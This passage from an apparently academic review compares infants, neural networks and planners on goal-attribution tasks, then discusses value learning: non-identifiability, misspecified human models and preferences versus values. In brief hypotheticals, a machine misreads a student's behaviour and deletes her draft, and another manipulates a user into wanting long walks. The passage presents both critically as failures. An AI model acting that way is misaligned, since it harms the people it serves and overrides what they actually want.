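Treger and Ullman stress that most of the models did worse than adults, although all eight could say which actors were animate. However, four models treated animate and inanimate actors differently, and three of those usually expected the animate actor to follow the object. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to expect both kinds of actor to go to the object's old place.

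As far as anyone outside the companies knows, nobody programmed a theory of agents into these models, so general training can apparently produce the expected answer. This may be partly because the training data included accounts of Woodward's famous experiment. The data can also include trillions of words and billions of captioned pictures, so the models' success doesn't show that an infant could learn the same thing from its own experience.

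### The observers side by side

The next table lists an expectation as missing only if researchers tested for it. AGENT, for example, has no test of tools or of goals specific to one agent.

| Observer | Input | Training data | Built-in structure | Compared with | Expectations shown | Expectations missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-month-olds on BIB | Video | Eleven months of life | Disputed | – | Object over place; efficient paths | No reliable sign of agent-specific goals or of skipping an unneeded tool; unclear for inefficient agents |
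| First three BIB networks | Pixels, plus the agent's moves for two of them | 28,000 BIB episodes | A summary of each agent | 11-month-olds | Efficient paths | Object over place; agent-specific goals; default efficiency; tool only when needed |
| Video transformer | Pixels, cut to three patches per frame | The same episodes | Attention | 11-month-olds | Object over place; efficient paths | Agent-specific goals; what the tool is for |
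| IRENE | Symbolic state | The same episodes | Graph of labelled items | 11-month-olds | Efficient paths; perhaps agent-specific goals | Object over place; tool use only partly learned |
| Li and colleagues' transformer | Pixels | BIB's four training tasks and twelve more | Attention | Answer keys from infant studies | Object over place on BIB; efficient paths | Object over place in a new scene; agent-specific goals; what the tool is for |
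| BIB planner | Symbolic state | 220 synthetic episodes, for tuning only | Object goals, preferences, planning, rules for keys | BIB's answer key | Object over place; agent-specific goals; efficient paths; tool only when needed | Default efficiency probably faint |
| BIPaCK | 3D scene description | AGENT trials, which it hardly needs | Planner and physics engine | Adults | Object over place; efficient paths; value from effort | None of those tested |
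| ToMnet-G | 3D scene description | Up to 1,920 AGENT trials | Graph | Adults | Efficient paths in familiar kinds of trial | Object over place when both objects are equally easy to reach; transfer to new kinds of trial |
| Vision-language models on the astronaut task | Still pictures | Pictures and text | None specific to agents | Adults | At best a weak sense of rewards | Terrain costs |
| Vision-language models on the toy swap | Video frames | Pictures and text | None specific to agents | Adults | Object over place in three of eight | Object over place in the other five |
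| GPT-4 on the kitchen search | Text | Mostly text | None specific to agents | Adults | None reliably | That someone who leaves a container's contents alone wants something else |
| BIP-ALM on the kitchen search | Text and video, turned into statements | A language model's text and 1,000 simulated videos | Inverse planner | Adults | Goals inferred from a search | The same inference, from text alone |

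Networks trained on the same episodes learned different things, so a result for one network may not hold for others. BC-MLP learned to expect agents to return to the old place, the two recurrent networks and IRENE learned no preference, and the video transformer learned to favour the object. Neural networks can therefore learn object goals from simple videos, but having enough videos doesn't guarantee that a given network will.

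The networks more consistently lacked the expectations that goals are specific to an agent and that an agent uses a tool only when needed, since simpler rules could explain most of the networks' apparent successes. But results from infants were also unclear on these two expectations, and on default efficiency for an agent that has moved inefficiently, so a network's failure in these cases is weak evidence that it differs from infants. Of the four expectations, only the preference for objects over places is both well supported in infants and clearly missing from several machines, so it matters most in deciding between built-in assumptions and learning.

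### The case for a built-in model of agents

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued for giving machines an early model of agents. In their view, people learn quickly because they build causal models of the world, and even infants have a simple intuitive physics and psychology that later learning depends on. A machine with the same start could explain an agent's movements by its goal and the effort of reaching it, and predict new movements from a few examples. The researchers leave open whether evolution or early experience supplies these ideas, and claim only that they are in place before the learning that depends on them.

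According to Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, as Stojnić and colleagues summarise it, infants begin with a small, abstract body of knowledge that evolution has given them and that suits any culture they might grow up in. Its concepts of agents form a connected set that covers causing things to happen, having goals, acting efficiently and being able to perceive one's surroundings.

The planners show how much built-in assumptions can reduce the need for data. After an agent makes eight trips to one object, the BIB planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to a ninth, without data from any other agent. Gandhi and colleagues similarly contrast infants, who probably need only eight videos of shapes on a grid to apply what they know, with networks, which need thousands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit their planner's success to its structured prior knowledge but claim high accuracy only for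 the environment a model was designed for.

But the planners' success doesn't show that the assumptions are necessary. Infants' performance on BIB is also only a loose fit with the idea that the concepts come as a set, since infants showed a reliable effect on only two of six tasks. A defender of core knowledge can blame the distracting newcomer and the unfamiliar key for the missing effects, but then the benchmark provides little support for that idea.

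### The case for learning

Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind replied in *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They agreed that human-like intelligence needs internal models, but they wanted machines to build them with as little hand-engineering as possible. Most real situations have no ready-made formal model, so an approach that depends on one may not work beyond simple worlds.

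Botvinick also helped design ToMnet, the network on which BIB's first networks are based. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) describes ToMnet as learning a prior instead of being given one. Its weights hold what it has learned about agents in general, and its summary of one agent corresponds to a Bayesian observer's updated beliefs about that agent. For simple agents that behaved at random, ToMnet learned to approximate the best possible Bayesian inference.

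A prior learned in this way depends on the agents in the training data. Suppose every possible strength of preference between blue and red is equally common among them. After n trips to blue and none to red, the best estimate of the probability of another trip to blue is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 2/3 after one trip and 9/10 after eight. If every agent in the training data always chooses the same object, one trip is enough for certainty. BIB's training agents never change their goals, so a single familiarization trial should be enough, and it nearly was for Hein and Diepold's video transformer.

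Networks that learn from such data still depend on built-in assumptions. BIB's designers wrote the program that generates the data, and they made its agents choose objects consistently and take short paths. A network trained on agents that return to favourite places would presumably expect other agents to do the same.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) accepts that ToMnet learned to infer goals and costs without a built-in idea of rationality, but still concludes that machines probably need some prior structure about rational action, because standard networks have had trouble representing false beliefs. This trouble is a reason to doubt that networks can easily learn about beliefs, but it has little bearing on whether they can learn about goals.

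### Learning by doing

Amanda Woodward also emphasises learning in her account of infants, but mainly learning from their own actions. On this view, infants come to understand reaching by reaching and tools by using them, so they build their knowledge of agents from these separate achievements.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with "sticky mittens". Three-month-olds can't yet grasp toys, so Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave them Velcro-covered mittens that toys stuck to. Some infants played with the mittens before watching an actor reach for one of two toys. When the toys then swapped places, these infants looked longer if the actor reached for the other toy, while infants who watched before playing did not. A few minutes of successful reaching had apparently helped the first group see someone else's reach as directed at an object.

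Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) used a similar method to test what infants learn from reaching experience. Their 3-month-olds used the mittens to pick up objects, then watched an actor reach over a barrier. They paid more attention when the reach was inefficient, while infants without successful reaching experience did not distinguish between efficient and inefficient reaches. The training included no barriers, so it probably did not teach the infants how people should get round them. More plausibly, it helped them identify the actor's goal, and they then applied an expectation of efficiency that they already had.

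Acting can't be the only way to learn to attribute object goals, though. The 3-month-olds tested by Woo and colleagues learned to expect reaches for a particular toy by watching someone reach for it in different places. The video transformer also came to favour objects, although it never controlled an agent. Woodward's account better explains why infants gave no sign of understanding the purpose of BIB's unfamiliar key.

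### Giving a network the concept of a goal

Treger and Ullman tested more directly whether a concept helps a network learn. In their experiment, first reported in March 2025, each picture showed an actor and two objects, and the network had to predict whether the actor would go left or right. Each actor appeared ten times in training, with the same goal object each time and a changing second object. The test used the same actors and goals with new second objects.

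One network received a description of the actor that included her goal, such as "girl with goal cake". The other received only "girl" and had to infer the goal from where she went. Both were trained on 320 items and tested on 80. The network given the goal reached 100% accuracy after about 20 passes through the training data, while the other reached about 82% after 100 passes and hardly improved after that.

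The network can get every item right just by learning that the actor goes to whichever object the label names, which doesn't require knowing what a goal is. Inferring a goal means working out from the girl's behaviour that she wants the cake, but the researchers had already done this and put the answer in the label. Even an infant born with a concept of goals would have to work out what each person wants.

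The comparison shows that the unlabelled network used its evidence poorly. A program that only counted which object each actor had chosen would have scored 100% without any label.

The researchers then retrained both networks on new actors with new goals. The labelled network was correct from the start, while the unlabelled one started at chance, which they interpret as limited transfer. But a single picture of a new girl between a cake and a bag contains no evidence of which she wants, so even a perfect learner would start at chance without the label. The unlabelled network did learn the second set faster than the first, which is some evidence of transfer.

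A second set of experiments is more informative because the extra label indicated only whether the actor was animate. The network still had to learn that animate actors follow objects and inanimate ones return to places. With 320 training sequences, the labelled network reached 100% on new target objects, while the unlabelled network reached about 80%. Four times as much data raised the unlabelled network only to 87%. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the words with arbitrary codes, so the networks weren't relying on previously learned associations with the word "animate".

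In another version, both networks could see whether an actor moved by itself. One first learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate from that cue and then used the result to predict behaviour, while the other learned to predict behaviour directly. The direct learner scored about 60% with the smallest training set and about 85% with the largest, while the two-step network was almost perfect. This is good evidence that learning a simple concept first can reduce the data needed, but not that the concept must be innate, because the network learned it from 320 examples. Those examples were labelled as animate or inanimate, though, and infants presumably don't get such labels.

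### Unequal experience and unequal input

The infants, networks and planners being compared differ in several ways at once. Infants have lived with other people for months before the test. The BIB networks learned about agents from four kinds of grid-world episode, and the planner was given a parsed scene and a ready-made theory.

Compared with infants, the networks lack variety of experience more than hours of it. If each of the 28,000 training episodes lasted two minutes, they would total about 930 hours. An 11-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had roughly 3,300 waking hours, less than four times as many, but she has seen people reach, walk, search, fail and try again, and has done some of this herself. Gandhi and colleagues meant the episodes to replace an infant's brief familiarization in the laboratory, not her earlier life.

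IRENE also used parsed scenes but failed on object goals, so parsed scenes alone don't explain the planner's advantage on that task. The advantage could have come from the planner's structure, from its list of possible goals, which included only objects, or from both. Nobody has reported how the planner performs when the list also includes places and it starts by treating objects and places as equally likely goals.

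### Video from a child's point of view

Networks trained on what infants see would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers have collected suitable video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children, but the main studies that trained networks on this video tested them on objects and physics rather than goals.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from 34 children, or about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the next, and predicts the rest. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a test in which a hand moves one or two objects. The test was fairly lenient, since the network was given the hand's new position and passed if its prediction was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. Parts of the network also tracked the hand when predicting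 how an object would move. That could be useful for learning about agents, but a network can predict that a hand will move an object without representing what the person wants.

In its present form, this network couldn't be used for the toy-swap test. It compares two frames less than half a second apart, so it has no memory of the agent's eight earlier trips. It also produces a blurred picture when the future is uncertain, which would be a problem if the agent could go to either toy.

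Another study got much worse results with the same kind of video. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a version of V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from three children. It scored 50%, the chance level, at telling possible from impossible events, while people scored 96%. Networks trained on other video, including one trained on over a million hours, did little better. The researchers suggest that children may learn physics partly by relating what they see to their own movements, which resembles Woodward's account of how infants learn about actions.

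The two tests are too different for their scores to show which network learned more. But Aw and colleagues also trained a V-JEPA model on their own head-camera video, and it did clearly worse on their physics test than the network they designed. They call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the learning machinery is innate while its content comes from experience. They think their results challenge the view that infants need extensive innate knowledge of objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* likewise questions whether core knowledge must be hardwired, though its evidence also concerns physics.

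Other studies using child-like data come closer to testing how networks understand agents, but they don't test object goals. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan and colleagues, 2024) trained video networks on head-camera recordings, partly to see whether they could learn action concepts. But a network can recognise reaching without expecting the person to reach for the same toy again. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) gave written reasoning tasks to two small language models trained on limited amounts of text. More training data improved their answers on several causal and physical tasks, but their answers about other people's beliefs remained fragile and depended on the format of the question. A search in October 2026 found no study that used BIB or a toy swap to test a network trained on head-camera video.

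### An experiment to separate the two views

A useful experiment would give two networks of equal size the same parsed scenes. One would have to infer a goal, which could be any object or place, and plan a route to it. The other would be an ordinary transformer that predicts the next move directly. Copies of each network would train on agents that seek objects, agents that seek places, or an even mixture of the two, with 100 to 100,000 episodes.

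If built-in structure mainly saves data, the goal-inferring network should need far fewer training episodes than the transformer, whichever agents it watches. If the transformer can match it after more varied training, the structure is helpful but unnecessary. Any preference for objects that remained after training on place-seeking agents would have to come from the network's design. Repeating the experiment with pixels instead of parsed scenes would show how much the parsing had helped. Another group of transformers could first train on head-camera video.

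The test should measure how strongly a network favours one kind of goal as well as which kind it favours, because two networks that both pass the ordinary toy swap could have very different assumptions. If, as before, an agent goes where it wants nine times out of ten, each trip to the usual place after the toys are swapped favours a place goal by nine to one. An observer who began at four to one for objects would favour the place after one such trip, while one who began at 100 to one would need three.

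To test Woodward's account, researchers could have one network control an agent that fetches objects while another watches recordings of the same trips. Both would see the same events, so any advantage for the first would have to come from acting.

Researchers can't choose what kind of people an infant grows up with, but they can run a small version of these experiments with 3-month-olds, who don't yet seem to favour object goals over place goals. One group could play with sticky mittens while another watched someone pick up the same toys. Each infant would then see one, two or four reaches that show whether the goal is the toy or its place, followed by the toy swap. If acting teaches infants that people reach for objects, the mitten group should need fewer of those reaches to expect an object goal, and more to expect a place goal.

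## Are human attributions the right target for value learning?

A machine that passes an infant-style test expects what infants or adults expect. Value learning instead aims to find out what a person wants in order to act on it. People often read each other's goals correctly, so a machine that matches their expectations will often be right about what a person wants, but when they misread a goal, it will be wrong too.

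### Three targets and one long walk

Suppose a woman walks around a building every morning to reach a bakery on the far side. A public passage through the building would save her five minutes, but she thinks it is a private entrance. An infant who saw the passage and expected her to move efficiently would expect her to use it. After many detours, the infant's expectation is harder to guess, because the results for BIB's inefficient agent were inconclusive. An adult neighbour might decide that she enjoys the walk. In fact, she wants bread and would be glad to save the five minutes.

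A machine that matches the infant's attribution will predict the wrong route, while one that matches the neighbour's will predict the right route but may start planning longer walks for her. Only a machine that works out what she wants will tell her about the passage.

A single accuracy score can hide which of these targets a benchmark uses. BIB takes its answer key from infant studies, while AGENT compares machines with adults. In Ying and colleagues' study, adults identified an agent's programmed goal 78% of the time, so a model that copied them perfectly would also have copied their errors.

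### A maximizer and a minimizer that act alike

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot identify what someone wants, even if the observer knows what that person would do in every situation. The paper models an agent as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only that behaviour, p(R).

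With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

and an agent that maximizes R always acts like one that minimizes −R. In the toy swap, the ball might be worth 1 and the bear 0 to a maximizer, or the ball −1 and the bear 0 to a minimizer. Both agents go to the ball and follow it to its new place. If effort counts too, its sign flips along with the rest, so both also take the short path. A machine could attribute either reward function to the agent and get the same paired accuracy. But if it then tried to help by handing over the more valuable toy, it would choose the ball on one account and the bear on the other.

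Moving the toys can show whether someone wants the ball or the left-hand spot, but no rearrangement of the scene can distinguish between these two accounts. Without assuming anything about the planner, a machine acting on someone's behalf cannot rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Flipping both signs hardly changes that length. They also construct accounts that are absurd but very short. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. In another, the agent wants to do whatever it does at every moment and never makes a mistake, so the woman wants each step of her detour for its own sake.

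These programs need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account must also specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is therefore longer, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

The sign-flip argument leaves a small gap, because a simplicity prior usually halves an account's probability for every extra bit of program. A difference of only ten bits would therefore favour the shorter account by about 1,000 to one. But which account is shorter depends on the programming language, and the absurd accounts may be shorter than both.

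The Bayesian planner that solved BIB avoids the problem by considering only positive values of β, which make better actions always more probable. If β could be negative, the planner would again have to consider that the agent might be a minimizer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that they cannot be learned from observation. People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

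Speech is behaviour too, so a listener who asks people what they want still has to assume that they mean what they say. The proof also doesn't show that the assumptions are innate. An infant can draw on its own wants, and a language model may pick up the assumptions from writers who already share them.

### Why start from people's assumptions?

If a machine has to make assumptions to infer goals from behavior, one advantage of using people's own assumptions is that its users already hold them and can predict how it will interpret their behavior. Someone who stops at a closed door with her arms full expects others to see that she wants it open. A machine that used a more accurate but unfamiliar theory might surprise her, and she would find it harder to notice and correct its errors.

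Human-like assumptions also often work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested value learning with and without the assumption that people are roughly rational. Simulated agents moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly and five had biases. Myopic agents, for example, saw only nearby rewards, and overconfident ones underestimated the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version, which was more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chose worse ones.

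A neural network had to infer the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour. A perfect planner then acted on the inferred rewards, and the researchers measured what percentage of the maximum possible true reward it collected. The table gives averages calculated from the published results for the twelve kinds of agent.

| How the machine links rewards to behaviour | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All |
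|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Starts as a near-perfect planner, then learns planner and rewards together | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learns planner and rewards together without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assumes perfect planning, with an exact calculation instead of a neural network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

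Starting from near-perfect planning raised the score from 3% to 86%. But when the researchers moved the walls, the network without that start predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that had it. The network without the start had learned how the agents would move but almost nothing about what they wanted. BIB scores networks only on prediction, so a network could score high on it and still have learned almost nothing about what agents want.

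### Mistakes read as wishes

The main argument against copying human attributions is that people overestimate one another's rationality. In the candy experiment, people's inferences agreed almost perfectly with a rational theory, but people's choices between gambles followed expected value far less closely. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly. Still, a machine that learned from people's explanations could overestimate people's rationality too, as some language models apparently do.

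Shah and colleagues describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline, and still misses it after several late nights. A machine that assumed the student chose this deliberately would conclude that the student likes losing sleep. A machine that assumed the wrong bias could do worse. If it attributed the behavior to a weakness for short-term pleasures, it might infer that the student enjoys writing at night and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

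Adults do make allowances for some errors, though. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed people an agent that took a long route to a vegetarian café when a shorter one would have led it past a donut store. Participants had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café, and they gave their highest ratings to the explanation that it was avoiding temptation.

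Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 today. A month ahead, $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44 and $100 on day 30 is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 comes. An agent that foresees this switch will avoid temptation, for example by keeping away from a donut store.

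In another experiment, 50 people saw an agent go to the donut store twice and the café once, and 54% inferred that it preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of error of 7 points. For 50 yes-or-no answers, 7 points is about one standard error, so the margin should be closer to 14. People were divided, and many did not treat the most frequent choice as the favourite. The agent's behaviour fits either preference, so the experiment can't show who was right. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as the standard for value-learning algorithms.

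Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, used a task that did have a right answer. Their simulated walkers crossed grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Walkers could pass through the pale squares in the blocks, but some overlooked these squares and treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred the pink goal but could reach it without using a pale square in only one of three grids. It went to yellow twice and pink once.

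Of 100 adults, 70 correctly inferred that she preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 were right. A standard algorithm that assumed every walker knew about the pale squares chose yellow with high confidence. The instructions told the adults that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it, and that some might not notice the pale squares. Without that hint, fewer than 70 might have suspected an oversight.

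Rane and colleagues' own model infers the reward and the walker's understanding of the grid together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the observed path and T̃ is how the walker thinks the grid works. To simplify, suppose she picks her favourite with probability 0.9 when she thinks both goals are within reach, and ignore her exact route. An observer who is sure she knows about the pale squares will be 90% confident that she prefers yellow. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to have known about them or overlooked them will be 83% confident that she prefers pink. If the observer puts the chance of an oversight at only 5%, confidence in pink falls to 40%. Allowing for mistakes helps, but the inferred preference then depends on how common the observer thinks mistakes are.

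Rane and colleagues conclude that a machine must work out which concepts a person is using before it can infer her values from her actions. Someone who doesn't apply for financial support may never have heard of it. Their experiment had only one possible misunderstanding, and the model already included it. In a real city there are many more, and each gives the machine another way to explain a choice without attributing a desire to the person. *Concept Alignment* (2024) extends the argument beyond reward inference.

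### How wrong can the model be?

No model of people will be exactly right, so value learning depends on how much small errors in the model distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that the distortion can be large in the worst case. When actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction places those differences at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

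Under a further condition, they show that the error stays within a limit:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

The numbers θ* describe the true reward, and θ̃ the inferred one. D measures how far the model's action probabilities π̃ are from the person's action probabilities π*, and is zero if they agree. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared distance between the two rewards, which lowers the limit on the distance itself by about 30%.

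Roughly, the condition is that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it does not become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this fails. They also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model were right, so they do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Mistaking a minimizer for a maximizer is not a small error in the model.

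Tests with simulated biases and with people both gave results consistent with the limit. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then mixed it with a near-perfect pilot in varying proportions to make increasingly accurate models of the players. The error in the inferred reward fell as the models improved. But each better model simply contained more of the imitated human behaviour, so the models moved straight towards the right answer, which may not happen when a psychologist corrects one bias and misses another.

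Shah and colleagues' results show the harm larger errors do. The assumption of perfect planning worked well for agents without noise, including biased ones, but the score fell from 87% to 47% when the agents were noisy. The researchers conclude that the inaccuracy of planning with a neural network far outweighs the benefit of learning a planner. That conclusion is fair for agents without noise, for which the exact calculation scored 96%. But averaged over all the agents, the learned planners beat the exact calculation by 14 to 18 points. All the agents were simulated, so it is uncertain which result is closer to what would happen with people.

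A known bias can even help an observer infer what an agent values. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational agent may avoid a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so its path gives no information about the rewards. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism learns more from the optimistic agent than from the rational one, but an observer who doesn't may misread its behavior.

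Recent work models particular sources of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers a person's memory limits from their actions. It assumes the person knows how the environment works, so it doesn't cover someone who wrongly believes a passage is closed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning to act well. They prove that some methods can recover such a learner's preferences, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

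Biased judgements also matter when people train language models by comparing answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the rationality parameter β with the answers being judged, whereas earlier methods varied it with the judge or the type of feedback. A judgement that is likely to be biased gets a low β, so it counts as weak evidence of which answer is better and has little influence on what the model learns.

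### Values behind preferences

It is also sometimes unclear what a person wants. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Even perfect predictions of when this person will smoke would not show whether a machine should help them get cigarettes or help them quit.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the work on the BIB planner, argues that preferences are the wrong final target. People construct preferences from reasons and values such as health or honesty, so a list of preferences without the reasons is a poor guide to new situations. The naive utility calculus also puts everything on one scale, but some values may not be comparable that way. Someone might struggle to choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom.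 If she were merely indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide it, but it may not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against each other where she can, and then acts. They accept that a single reward scale is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. But they think a general assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate, instead of maximizing its user's preferences.

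They also propose to treat many human errors as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and think this may avoid non-identifiability. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version that explains biases as optimal in an ancestral environment, and objected that it is extremely difficult to carry out and wrongly equates human goals with evolution's. The objection has less force against a model that only limits how far people plan ahead. But that model still assumes that people use their limited thinking to get what is good for them. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, so the model does not show that a machine can do without them.

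A defender of preferences can also reply that a good assistant still has to know what its user is trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, since in their analysis, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the other agent's goals. Their proposal therefore changes what a machine should do with an inferred goal more than it reduces the need to infer one.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adds that AI systems influence what people come to want. A machine that persuaded the woman to love long walks would fully satisfy her new preference. A measure that counted only satisfied preferences would rate it as highly as a machine that told her about the passage. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an institute at the Technical University of Munich, also stresses that preferences differ in how well they reflect people's needs.

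### What a pass on an infant task could license

A machine that learns from behaviour needs the skill that the toy swap tests. Without it, the household robot will keep bringing whatever mug hangs on the left-hand hook. If people tell a machine what they want, it could manage without that skill, though it would still have to interpret what they say.

The efficiency expectation is more useful as a prior. Shah and colleagues' network learned almost nothing about rewards when it had neither a similar starting point nor tasks with known rewards. But a machine must be able to revise this expectation, or it will explain every mistake by attributing a goal the agent doesn't have. BIB's inefficient agent tests whether a machine can do this, but the agent's programmed goal would be a better standard than infants' responses.

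Some passing results support neither conclusion. A network that has learned when a barrier usually disappears can pass a version of the key task without having learned what the key is for. Even a network that predicts every trip correctly may not represent any outcome as good for the agent.

A test of value learning would have the machine watch an agent and then help it, and would score the help against the agent's real goal. Three agents could take the same long way round a building, one because it has overlooked a passage through it, one to avoid a temptation inside, and one because it likes the walk. The machine could point out the passage and watch the next trip. The first agent should now take the short way. The other two would still go round, and to tell them apart the machine would need to watch them in a place without the temptation.
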